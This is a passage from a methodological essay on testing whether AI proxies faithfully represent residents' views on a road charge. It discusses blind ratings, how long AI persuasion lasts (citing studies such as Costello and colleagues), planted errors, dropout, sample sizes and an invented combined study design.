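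People can still guess which text the AI wrote when the label is hidden, so researchers should ask Anna and the other residents for their guesses after the ratings. If residents guess right far more often than half the time, something revealed the source, and their attitudes to AI may have affected the ratings. Researchers shouldn't simply drop everyone who guessed right, because some residents will assume that the AI wrote the text they liked less, so their guesses depend on their ratings.

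In ordinary use, people will know that an AI speaks for them. Researchers can therefore reveal the source after the blind ratings and ask people to rate the texts again. Only the blind ratings compare the texts fairly, but the second ratings show whether people would accept being represented by an AI.

### When the proxy and the human writer tie

Suppose residents endorse the proxy's statements and the human writer's equally often. The proxy's success then can't come from some special power of AI text to flatter or persuade. But both texts may have persuaded the residents to the same extent, and the tie would look just the same. In this invented example, each resident gives an interview about the road charge and then reads one statement or none:

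| Residents | Position of the statement | Endorsed it | View before | View after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the proxy's statement | 60 | 80% | 40 | 52 |
| Read the human writer's statement | 60 | 80% | 40 | 52 |
| Read no statement | none | none | 40 | 42 |

Both statements were 20 points too favourable to the charge, and each moved its readers by (52 − 40) − (42 − 40) = 10 points. Two writers working from the same interview can easily make the same mistake. If residents spent most of the interview talking about faster ambulances and mentioned the cost only once, both the proxy and the human may conclude that the residents support the charge more than they do.

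In an exploratory analysis of the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator, Tessler and colleagues found that people's views converged by a similar amount whether their group preferred the AI's statement or the human mediator's. They suggest that the mediation process itself, rather than anything particular to the AI, may bring people together. That is a reasonable reading, but members saw both statements in every round, so the analysis can't show which one changed their views. Groups that preferred the human mediator's statement may also have differed from the others to begin with.

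A tie may also mean that the study missed a small difference. If 200 residents each choose between the two texts and split evenly, the true preference for the proxy could still be anywhere from about 43 to 57 percent. The Habermas Machine's 56 percent falls inside that range.

The proxy may win because its text persuaded residents to change their views more than the human writer's did. To check this, researchers can randomly choose which text each resident reads first and ask for her view again before showing her the other. If the proxy's text moves residents' views 10 points towards its position and the human writer's moves them 3, the proxy's text is more persuasive, even if residents endorse both equally often.

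## Asking again after a week, a month or two months

When a resident says that a statement about the road charge represents her, she has usually just read it. She still remembers its phrases, and the interviewer may still be in the room. Researchers can wait a few weeks and ask her again. They hope that the persuasive effect of good writing will fade as she forgets the text, but that she will still endorse the statement if it describes her view accurately. If they are right, an endorsement she gives after the wait would deserve more trust than one she gives immediately after reading.

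This works only if persuasion wears off during the wait. Several experiments have measured how much of it does.

### A reversed answer, one week later

The survey in the Swedish park couldn't show whether people kept the views they had accepted by mistake, because the researchers revealed the trick soon afterwards. In a later project, they waited a week. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) describes two experiments at Lund University, with 140 and 232 participants.

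Participants rated 12 political statements on a tablet, from 0 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree). One was that the state should take over schools from local councils. The tablet then showed them four of their answers, but it had moved two of these to the opposite side of the scale. Half the participants only read out the statement and the position shown, while the rest also explained why they held that view. They could change any answer by pressing a button, but they accepted about half of the altered ones.

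Participants rated the same statements on paper, mixed with new ones, a few minutes later and again after about a week. The researchers had chosen at random which answers to alter, so the fairest test compares all the altered answers, including those participants corrected, with all the unaltered ones.

| Participants | Shift towards the false answer after minutes | After a week | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
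| 140 | 12.8 points | 4.6 points | 36% |
| 232 | 12.1 points | 7.3 points | 60% |

The shift was larger for the altered answers that people had accepted. After a week, 41 percent of these in the smaller experiment and 47 percent in the larger one were still on the wrong side of the midline, compared with 12 and 17 percent of unaltered answers. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect a little, because people were less confident about the altered answers they accepted, and less confident opinions tend to lie near the middle, where a small drift can carry them across the midline.

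Explaining a false answer made its influence stronger. In pooled estimates from both experiments, people who had accepted and explained one were still about 20 points from their original view a week later, compared with about half that for people who had only read it out. Asking a resident to explain why a statement represents her may therefore entrench any errors in it.

The experiments can't rule out that some participants may have remembered the false answer and repeated it to be consistent, without changing their minds. Swaps also don't always have lasting effects. Strandberg and colleagues cite an experiment with faces in which people's preferences shifted at first but not a week later. Still, a false statement of someone's own view can influence their answers for at least a week, even when nobody argues for that view.

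### How much AI persuasion lasts

Chatbots that do argue can have an effect for longer. In Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025, adults in the UK discussed political issues with language models that had instructions to persuade them. They rated their agreement with a set of statements from 0 to 100 before and after. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions about 9 points further than in a control group that had no such conversation. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained, or 3 to 4 points. (The paper's supplement has the full follow-up results.)

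*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that more than half of a chatbot's persuasive effect remained after five weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 5,198 people to talk with a chatbot that argued for giving undocumented immigrants cheaper college tuition, watch a teacher make the same case on video, or watch an unrelated video. Compared with the unrelated video, the chatbot raised support for immigrants by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, and 0.206 points remained at the follow-up. The teacher's effect fell from 0.349 to 0.196 points. The two effects faded at almost the same rate, so the rate probably can't show whether an AI or a person did the persuading. Thirty-four percent of participants did not complete the follow-up.

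An earlier experiment, reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), found no fading. It asked 774 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed. An AI condensed each description into one sentence, and participants rated their belief in that sentence from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds, starting from the participant's own reasons. A control group talked with it about firefighters, American healthcare, or cats and dogs.

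Costello and colleagues found that belief fell by 16.8 points more among people whose theory the AI had argued against than in the control group. They asked again after ten days and two months, and found no significant change since the end of the conversation. At two months, the 95 percent confidence interval for the change ran only from about −2.2 to 2.3 points. About 16 percent of participants had dropped out by ten days and 32 percent by two months.

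Those are the original figures, and *Science* has since warned readers about problems with the data. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers reported that the corrected results had the same direction, statistical significance and approximate size. In September 2026 they released a corrected dataset, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, which reduces the sample from 774 to 748. Its summary still says that the effect lasted two months.

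The basic effect also has independent support. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says he and his students reproduced the results in two experiments, though he doesn't mention a two-month follow-up. A 2026 study of chatbots and moral values also reported changes that were still present about two weeks later.

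| Source of the influence | Wait | Share of the first effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed answers (Strandberg and colleagues) | 1 week | 36% and 60% |
| GPT-4o on political issues (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Chatbot on immigration (Chen and colleagues) | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Teacher's video on immigration (Chen and colleagues) | 5 weeks | 56% |
| GPT-4 Turbo on conspiracy theories (Costello and colleagues) | 2 months | Nearly all |

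The experiments differ too much to give a single rate at which the effects fade. Costello and colleagues think their effect lasted because people had seriously considered the AI's evidence. If they are right, a proxy's statement that gives strong reasons may influence a resident for longer than one that only states a position.

### Why a lasting endorsement can still be wrong

In the first road-charge example, reading a statement that was 20 points too favourable moved residents by 13 points. If that influence faded as it did in the two experiments on political issues, 5 to 7 of the 13 points would remain after about a month. If it lasted as it did with conspiracy theories, nearly all 13 would remain. So a resident who still endorses the statement when asked again may do so because it changed her mind.

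Fading is more informative. If residents move towards a statement and then drift back, while the unexposed group stays where it was, the statement probably influenced them only temporarily. Researchers should then give less weight to the endorsements they collected just after residents read it.

But endorsement can also fall when a text was accurate. In a further experiment by Costello and colleagues, about 91 percent of participants said the AI's one-sentence summary had captured their belief correctly. The AI then argued against that belief. Someone who gave up the belief would no longer endorse the summary, although it was accurate when the AI wrote it. A proxy's statement can go out of date in the same way.

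### Rating the text again or stating the view afresh

After a delay, researchers can show the resident the same statement and ask whether it still represents her, or they can ask for her view without showing her the statement.

Showing the statement again tests whether her approval lasts, which matters if a council will use the statement weeks after she approved it. But rereading the text also reminds her of it, so this test can't show what she would have thought without a reminder. To learn whether the first reading had a lasting effect on her view, researchers need to ask for her view again without showing her the statement, as Strandberg and colleagues did with their paper questionnaires. Researchers who want to run both tests should ask for her view before showing the statement again.

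The two can give very different pictures. In this invented example, residents read a proxy's statement that stands at 60 on the 100-point scale:

| | Before | Just after | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| View of residents who read the statement | 40 | 55 | 43 |
| View of the unexposed group | 40 | 42 | 43 |
| Residents who endorse the statement | none | 80% | 76% |

As before, exposure accounts for 13 points just after the reading. A month later it accounts for (43 − 40) − (43 − 40) = 0, so the residents' average view is back where it would have been without the statement. That average is now 17 points away from the statement, yet 76 percent still say the statement represents them.

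A researcher who only showed residents the statement again would report that their approval of it had lasted. The proxy was 20 points off from the start, and lasting persuasion can't explain, at least on average, why residents still approve of its statement. They may find it vague enough to accept, like how it is written, or remember saying yes the first time. The second reading may also have persuaded them again.

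Asking for their view again right after the second reading would help separate these explanations. If their view rises from 43 to 54, the text has probably persuaded them again. If it stays at 43, they are approving a statement well away from what they think.

If the residents had instead stayed at 55, with endorsement still at 76 percent, both delayed measures would have made the proxy look accurate, and only a comparison with their prior view would have shown that it was wrong.

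A number can also return to its old value while the reasons behind it change. A resident may go back to 40 but now mention faster ambulances, which she never brought up before reading about them in the statement. Researchers should therefore also ask for her reasons again, and have readers who don't know which group she was in compare the new reasons with her interview.

### Remembering the first rating

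A resident who remembers approving a statement may approve it again just to be consistent. A longer wait helps, but researchers can also measure this effect. Everyone reads the statement at the start, but only a random half rate it then, and a month later everyone rates it. If 76 percent of the residents who rated it before endorse it, compared with 66 percent of those rating it for the first time, the earlier rating raised endorsement by about 10 percentage points.

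People may also remember the number they gave for their own view. Strandberg and colleagues made this harder by switching from a tablet to paper and adding six new statements to the six old ones. They told participants that some statements might reappear because each questionnaire was a random selection from the same collection. This gave people a reason not to treat the repeated statements as a memory test.

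### Changes of mind during the wait

Over a month, the council may change the proposed charge, or a resident's brother may stop working nights. Comparison with the unexposed group accounts for the effect of such events on average opinion. The unaltered answers served as a similar comparison for Strandberg and colleagues, and between 12 and 17 percent of those answers crossed the midline in one week without any false feedback.

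Using other questions in this way is riskier when the text contains arguments, because these can change people's answers to the other questions too. In the experiment by Costello and colleagues, people's average belief in conspiracy theories that the AI had not discussed also fell by about 3 points, and most of this drop remained after two months. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes newer experiments by the same team, which suggest that one conversation may even make people less susceptible to conspiracy theories about future events. Using a separate group that has not seen the text as the comparison avoids this problem.

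It can't explain why one particular resident changed her mind, though. People often misremember what they used to believe, so it's better to ask her what has happened since the interview that bears on the charge than whether her view has changed. If she says that her brother now works days, researchers can compare this with her earlier reason for opposing the charge. They should ask before she sees the statement again, because it may suggest an answer.

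### People who don't come back

Residents who disliked their proxy's statement may be less willing to return. Suppose 160 of 200 residents (80 percent) endorse their statements at first. A month later, 120 of those 160 return, but only 20 of the other 40 do. Even if nobody has changed their mind, approval seems to have grown from 80 to 86 percent, because 120 of the 140 who returned endorse their statements.

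Comparing the same people at both times removes this illusion, because endorsement among the 140 who returned was already 86 percent at the start. Researchers can also calculate the lowest and highest possible endorsement among all 200 residents. If all 60 missing residents would now say no, endorsement is 120 ÷ 200 = 60 percent, and if all would say yes, it is 180 ÷ 200 = 90 percent. Researchers can't narrow this range without making assumptions about who left.

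Costello and colleagues checked whether dropout could have biased their follow-up results. Nearly equal shares of the treatment and control groups dropped out. Among people whose theory the AI had argued against, those who returned had started with about the same level of belief as those who didn't. This is reassuring, but the people the AI had persuaded most could still have been more willing to return. Comparing how much returners and non-returners had changed their belief by the end of the conversation would test that directly.

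The researchers also recalculated the effect as if everyone who dropped out had returned to their original belief, and it was still 12.7 points. That calculation counted 14 percent of participants as missing, but nearly a third were missing after two months. If all of the missing participants had reverted, the effect would shrink by about a third, to roughly 11 points. That is still large, so dropout alone is unlikely to explain the result.

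Preventing dropout is better than correcting for it. Strandberg and colleagues gave each participant two cinema tickets for attending two sessions a week apart. In the smaller of their two experiments, only four of 150 people failed to return. In the larger, they lost 32 of 264 to missed sessions or faulty equipment.

Studies with a delay also need many more people, because the effect has usually shrunk by the time researchers ask again. If residents' answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, 58 people in each group give researchers an 80 percent chance of detecting a 13-point effect just after the reading. If 40 percent of that effect remains after a month, they need about 360 in each group to detect the remaining 5.2 points. If a third of participants drop out, they have to recruit about 540 in each group. A study with only 58 in each group would probably find no significant effect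 after a month, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that the influence had gone.

Researchers testing whether planted false statements have a lasting influence can't reveal them until after the final questionnaire, so some residents could spend weeks with a mistaken idea of their own view. Strandberg and colleagues telephoned the people who hadn't come back and explained the trick.

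## What each control rules out, and a design that combines them

A month's wait weakens some kinds of persuasion, but it doesn't rule out vagueness, because a statement that suits almost anyone will still do so a month later. The other controls have gaps too, so researchers need to know which ones to combine.

In the table, "rules out" means the explanation can't produce a good result on the comparison in that row. "Reduces" means the explanation could still produce part of a good result, and "leaves open" means the control makes little difference to the explanation. "Errors let pass" covers residents who miss a mistake and those who notice it but politely say nothing.

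| Control | Persuasion | Generic acceptance | Flattery | Good writing | Source label | Errors let pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the prior view or held-out answers | Rules out | Reduces | Reduces | Rules out | Rules out | Rules out |
| Unexposed group, or a lean assigned at random | Reduces | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open |
| Planted errors | Reduces | Leaves open | Leaves open | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |
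| Stranger's text, rated blind | Reduces | Rules out | Reduces | Rules out | Rules out | Reduces |
| Human-written text, rated blind | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open | Rules out | Leaves open |
| View and rating repeated after a month | Reduces | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open |

### The less obvious entries

Comparing a proxy with the person's earlier answers reduces generic acceptance but doesn't eliminate it, because common answers match most people. Park and colleagues matched 59 percent of survey answers by choosing the most common one. *A More Complete Picture of Personality* (Borkenau and Leising, 2016) illustrates this problem with an imaginary man called Tim. On scales from 0 to 9, Tim scores 5 for laziness, 7 for self-assurance and 7 for friendliness, while the average person scores 3, 6 and 8. A description that gave Tim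 the average scores would correlate at 0.92 with his real ones, although it contains no information about him.

They correct for this by subtracting the average person's score on each trait from Tim's. This leaves +2, +1 and −1, so Tim is lazier, more self-assured and less friendly than most people. Only someone who knows something about Tim can match that pattern. Studies of how well people judge one another now often separate the two kinds of agreement, as *Who Did I Swipe On?* does for online dating.

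No control in the table rules out flattery. Lee found that people believed favourable predictions more readily than unfavourable ones, and a resident may also describe herself favourably. If both the questionnaire and the interview make her sound more public-spirited than she is, a flattering proxy will match her recorded answers.

A stranger's text helps more, because flattery that would please anyone raises both ratings. Such flattery may narrow the gap between them, since Borkenau and Leising report that favourable descriptions of different people resemble one another more than unfavourable ones. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* also cites evidence that the wish to look good has very little influence on agreement about what is distinctive in a person. A proxy could still flatter Anna in a way that fits only her, for example by praising her loyalty to her brother.

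The writing-assistant experiments of Jakesch and colleagues and the travel group of Hewitt and colleagues both showed that an AI had changed average opinion. Neither method can identify whose opinions the AI changed, so the entry for persuasion is "reduces".

Planted errors, like the reversed statements in the park survey by Hall and colleagues, contradict views that residents have recorded. They measure how often people approve something false for any reason, including persuasion and good prose. They don't help with vague statements, which pass as accurate because they contradict nothing.

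A blind comparison with a human writer rules out only the effect of knowing who wrote the text. When Tessler and colleagues found that groups preferred an AI's statements to a human mediator's, both texts could have been persuasive, flattering or vague. A tie can also mislead, because a proxy's clearer writing may make up for a less accurate account. In the main experiment by Röttger and colleagues, blind readers rated AI-assisted paragraphs 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative than the writers' own, on a 100-point scale. The comparison is still useful for learning whether a person with the same interview could have done the job as well.

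The table omits warnings because they have worked poorly. In a second experiment with 669 writers, Röttger and colleagues showed some of them a pop-up warning that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warning did not significantly increase how often writers edited the AI's text or reduce their preference for it.

### Three quantities to measure

Endorsement combines several things that researchers can measure separately. Individuality is how much better a person's own text suits them than one made for somebody who disagrees with them:

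individuality = rating of own proxy's text − rating of a disagreeing stranger's text.

The stranger has to disagree with the person because like-minded people make poor decoys for each other. Subtracting the stranger's rating works roughly like subtracting the average profile, as Borkenau and Leising do. They report that agreement on what is distinctive about a person rises with acquaintance, as expected if that agreement reflects knowledge of the person.

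Pull is how far reading a text draws people towards it:

pull = movement towards the text − the same movement in the unexposed group.

Movement is the distance between a person's view and the text before they read it, minus the distance afterwards. For the unexposed group, researchers measure the distance to the text that each person's proxy wrote but the person never saw.

Fidelity is how close the proxy came to the person's prior view. Researchers measure the distance between the two and compare it with the distance between the person's own answers on two occasions, both before the person has read anything. The results should include both distances, not just their ratio.

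A proxy that does as well as the person's own second answer is still not perfect. Suppose a resident's answers vary by chance around a settled view. Her two answers both contain this variation, but a proxy that states her settled view exactly has none of its own. If the variation follows a normal curve, the perfect proxy's average distance from her first answer is

1/√2 = 0.71

times the distance between her two answers. With a retest distance of 8 points, a perfect proxy would be off by 5.7.

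Researchers should also compare how strongly the resident and her proxy express the view. In a study by Röttger and colleagues, AI assistance made writers seem more confident, but mostly those who had seemed hesitant. Writers near the bottom of the confidence range gained 18.3 points, and those near the top gained 2.6. A proxy could therefore correctly report a hesitant resident's position as 40 but make her sound sure of it.

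Reasons are harder to put on a scale, but researchers can compare the resident's written explanation with those written by her proxy and by a stranger's proxy. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* reports a comparison of this kind that required no ratings. People's writing was closer in meaning to their own twin's than to a randomly chosen twin's.

### The combined study, step by step

The study needs 1,400 residents, because a person who has read several texts can't show which one changed her mind.

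1. Record the view. Residents answer 40 questions about local transport, including where they stand on the road charge from 0 to 100, how strongly they hold that view, and why. They answer again a week later. This gives the retest distance and a chance to catch misread questions. One participant in the study by Yun and colleagues realised that she had misread parts of her questionnaire only after seeing the AI's version.

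2. Hold back some answers. Researchers set aside ten of the 40 answers and all the written reasons. The interviewer avoids those ten questions but does ask about the charge, since a proxy that is supposed to repeat people's views has to hear them.

3. Build the proxy and the other texts. Researchers interview everyone and save each proxy's first statement. A human writer works from the same transcript to the same length, and the model writes a generic text with no information about the resident. For the stranger's text, researchers choose someone at least 30 points away on the charge before they read what any proxy wrote. They remove names and other giveaways, and independent readers then place every text on the 100-point scale.

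4. Randomise who sees which text. One group of 400 reads only their own proxy's text, and another 400 read only a stranger's. A third group of 200 reads all four texts in random order. The remaining 400 read nothing, although they too have had the interview and researchers have built their proxies.

5. Rate blind. Researchers tell readers that each text may describe them or somebody else, and don't say who wrote it. Readers rate how well it represents their view from 1 to 7. The group with four texts then guesses which ones an AI wrote.

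6. State the view afresh. Researchers take the texts away and ask everyone for their position, strength of opinion and reasons. The unexposed group answers at the same time.

7. Repeat after a month. Residents state their view first, then report any events that might have changed it, and only then see their texts and rate them again. When this is finished, researchers reveal which text was which and show residents their original answers.

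### Reading an invented set of results

Suppose the 200 residents who read all four texts give these average ratings:

| Text | Just after reading | A month later |
|---|---|---|
| Own proxy's | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| Disagreeing stranger's | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Generic | 4.7 | not repeated |
| Human-written, about the resident | 5.7 | not repeated |

Residents rated their own proxy's text 5.8 out of 7 on average, but they also gave 4.9, well above the middle of the scale, to a text by the proxy of a stranger who disagreed with them. Individuality is the difference, 5.8 − 4.9 = 0.9 points. Most of the proxy's high rating is therefore weak evidence that it knows the individual.

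The proxy's lead over the generic text is slightly larger, at 1.1 points, and measures how much the personal material added to the rating. The stranger's text was rated only 0.2 points above the generic one, so sounding like some particular person added very little to its rating, unless its opposing view lowered the rating about as much as the personal detail raised it.

The human writer's text scored within 0.1 points of the proxy's, so someone with the transcript and enough time could apparently have written something residents liked about as much.

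After a month, the average rating of the proxy's text had fallen by 0.6 points and that of the stranger's text by 0.4. Much of the drop was common to both texts, perhaps because residents were less eager to please or the novelty had gone. Individuality fell from 0.9 to 0.7. That 0.2-point drop could be persuasion wearing off or chance. If residents' differences between the two ratings typically change by 1.5 points either way over the month, the 95 percent range for the drop is about 0 to 0.4.

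These ratings don't show whether the proxy matched the prior view or changed it. For that, researchers need the groups that read one text or none:

| Group | Distance from the text before | Distance after | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read own proxy's text | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| Unexposed, own proxy's text hidden | 14 | 12 | 2 |
| Read a stranger's text | 40 | 33 | 7 |
| Unexposed, a stranger's text hidden | 40 | 39 | 1 |

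The pull of a resident's own proxy was 6 − 2 = 4 points, and the pull of the stranger's was 7 − 1 = 6.

To assess fidelity, suppose residents' two answers before the interview differed by 8 points on average. The proxy was 14 points from the prior view, a much larger gap than the one between residents' own answers. After reading, residents were only 8 points from the text. A researcher who had asked for their view only at the end might have concluded that the proxies were as reliable as the residents' own second answers.

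The proxies in this example had learned something about individuals, but they also made sizeable errors and moved people's views some way towards those errors. The average rating of 5.8 would not have shown the errors or their effect on people.

### Picking out one's own text from four

After the final questionnaire, 100 residents from the unexposed group can take a recognition test, because they haven't seen any of the texts. Each reads their own proxy's text and three from strangers who disagree with them, then tries to pick their own. The human-written text can't be one of the four because it also describes the resident.

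Guessing would produce 25 correct choices on average, with a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 4.3.

Suppose 40 residents choose correctly. That is about 3.5 standard deviations above chance, and guessing would do at least as well only about seven times in 10,000. The result is strong evidence that some residents recognised something. It is much weaker evidence that the proxies are good. With four texts instead of three, the astrology formula for the share *r* who recognise their text becomes

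*r* + (1 − *r*)/4 = 0.40, so *r* = 0.20.

Only one resident in five recognised their text. With 100 people, the 95 percent range for *r* is also wide, from about 7 to 33 percent.

The number of residents needed depends on the question. About 70 would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a true success rate of 40 percent. If the true rate were 30 percent, researchers would need about 610. They would need about 660 to estimate *r* to within 5 percentage points. A study with 20 residents would be too small even to detect a 40 percent success rate, since guessing produces eight or more correct choices about one time in ten.

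Carlson's astrology test suggests adding two groups. One is 100 people whom none of the four texts describes. They should choose from the same sets, to check that the proxies' texts aren't simply more appealing than the decoys. If this group chooses the target text 33 times, the residents' lead of seven could easily be chance.

Another 100 residents should each look for the paragraph that researchers wrote from that resident's recorded answers. If only 42 find it, the proxies' score of 40 is about as good as the test allows. If 85 find it, the proxies have left out or misstated much of what makes residents recognisable.

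About 25 people are enough to detect individuality of 0.9 if the difference between a resident's two ratings has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Pull takes more people to detect. If residents' movement has a standard deviation of 20 points, researchers need about 390 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a pull of 4. If half of that pull has faded after a month, they need nearly 1,600 in each group to detect what remains. Adjusting for residents' prior views can reduce these numbers.

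### A text that starts nearer

Individuality may still include some persuasion, because the two texts probably affect readers differently. A resident's own proxy usually starts closer to her view. She may accept a text 14 points from her view as a better version of her own opinion and dismiss one 40 points away.

Research on advice gives some support to this worry. Yaniv, a psychologist, found that people gave advice less weight the further it was from their first opinion. Weight means the share of the gap between first opinion and advice that a person closes, so someone who estimates 100, hears 200 and changes to 130 has given the advice a weight of 30 percent.

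In six experiments reported in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015), people estimated quantities such as the calories in a food, then saw advice and could revise their answer. They gave little weight to advice very close to their first estimate, mainly because they often ignored it. In one experiment, they ignored the closest advice about 80 percent of the time, but more distant advice only about 40 percent of the time. Across all six experiments, the weight rose until the advice differed from the first estimate by about 60 percent, then seemed to decline slightly.

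In points instead of shares, people's movement was larger when the advice was further away. Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar result in political persuasion. Their chatbot conversations had an average effect of 9.4 points, but the effect was 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position and so had more room to move.

Whether this inflates individuality depends on how residents rate texts. Suppose a rating falls by 1 point for every 30 points between the text and the reader's current view. Before any persuasion, the stranger's text is 40 points away and the resident's own is 14, so the stranger's text is rated 26/30 = 0.87 lower. After the texts pull their readers 6 and 4 points closer, the distances are 34 and 10 and the difference in ratings is 0.80, so persuasion has made individuality slightly smaller.

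A yes-or-no question gives a different result. If residents endorse any text within 12 points of their current view, they would reject both texts at first. After the same pulls, they would endorse their own proxy's text, which is now 10 points away, but still reject the stranger's, which is far outside the range. Persuasion would then account for the entire difference in endorsement, even though the stranger's text moved people further. Researchers should therefore use a rating scale to measure individuality.

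The rating scale is also somewhat vulnerable to persuasion. If a resident's own text moved her view 10 points toward it and the stranger's text moved it only 2, the difference in ratings would grow from 0.87 to 1.13, and almost a quarter of it would come from persuasion. This could happen with proxies even though it didn't with calories, because a person may welcome a text that sounds like her and resist one that doesn't. The design includes groups that read a single text to test for this.

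A near text can also affect people without changing their positions. Schultze and colleagues found that people grew more confident in their estimates when the advice was close to them, even if they didn't change the estimates. A resident might stay at 40 after reading her proxy's statement but feel much surer of her position, and like the statement better as a result. Her pull would be zero, so researchers should calculate the change in strength of opinion separately.

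### When one control changes another

In their last experiment, Schultze and colleagues asked half of the 98 students to rate how similar the advice was to their own initial estimate before they made a final estimate. The students who did this rating gave the advice about 8 percentage points less weight than the others.

The combined study asks residents nearly the same question when they rate a text. In the invented results, people's own proxies closed 4 points of a 14-point gap, or 29 percent. If rating the text first lowers that share by 8 percentage points, the proxies would have closed about 5 points without the rating. Researchers can check for this effect by having a random half of the single-text groups state their view before they rate the text.

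Reading four texts together may also change how residents judge each one. After reading a stranger's statement that is plainly wrong, Anna may rate a roughly right one higher than she would have on its own. Researchers can measure this effect by comparing ratings from the group that read four texts with ratings from the groups that read one. If residents' own texts average 5.8 when read with the others and 5.5 when read alone, reading them together has added 0.3.

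The repeated questions may make residents more critical too. The preprint *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias* suggests that asking people's views beforehand need not bias the results, but the combined study also adds a retest, a long interview and a warning that the text may describe somebody else. To measure how much difference the extra steps make, the study could add another 200 residents who only give the interview, read their proxy's text and rate it. Their ratings would also be closest to what a council would see in ordinary use.

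The combined study uses every control in the table except planted errors, because the suspicion they cause could lower both the ratings and the pull. Researchers who want to know how many errors residents let pass should measure that in a separate group.

### Changes of mind that may be improvements

Suppose a resident opposes the charge because she thinks night workers will have to pay it. Her proxy's statement correctly mentions that the charge ends at 7 pm, and she moves from 40 to 55. Her neighbour also moves from 40 to 55, because his proxy's statement wrongly claims that a similar charge halved ambulance times in another city. The two residents have the same pull and may give the same rating, and a month later both may still be at 55.

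Most people would say she improved her view and he was misled. The controls can't distinguish the two cases, because they measure only whether a text changed someone's mind and by how much. The prior view is a fair standard for accuracy, but it may be worse than the view that replaced it.

People give more weight to texts that already resemble their opinion, but this pattern can't distinguish a bias towards familiar opinions from sensible judgment either. *Why Do People Give Less Weight to Advice the Further It Is...?* shows mathematically that a rational person could do the same if they know more about their own competence than about the adviser's. Advice far from their own estimate then gives them a reason to doubt the adviser.

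Researchers can look for signs of a considered change by checking the facts in the text, which would separate the two residents here. But many disagreements about a road charge are about what matters more, such as cleaner air or the cost to people who have to drive, and checking facts can't settle those. A good explanation doesn't prove that someone reflected, since people in the park survey argued fluently for the reverse of what they had marked. Researchers can also show residents the best arguments on the other side and ask again, but those who keep their new view may just have become stubborn about it.

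A pull of zero isn't always a good result. In the budget experiment by Anthis and colleagues, participants changed their own budgets less when an agent spoke for them than when they joined the discussion themselves. One risk of such agents, according to the researchers, is that the person isn't there to reconsider and update their beliefs. A proxy that repeats a resident's first opinion perfectly may cause her to miss an argument she would have been glad to hear.

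When a resident's view changes, researchers can show her the old and new versions, each with the reasons she gave at the time, and ask which one the council should receive. She has the right to choose, and a consultation should respect her choice. But her choice can't prove that the new view is better, because she chooses after reading the text that may have changed her mind.
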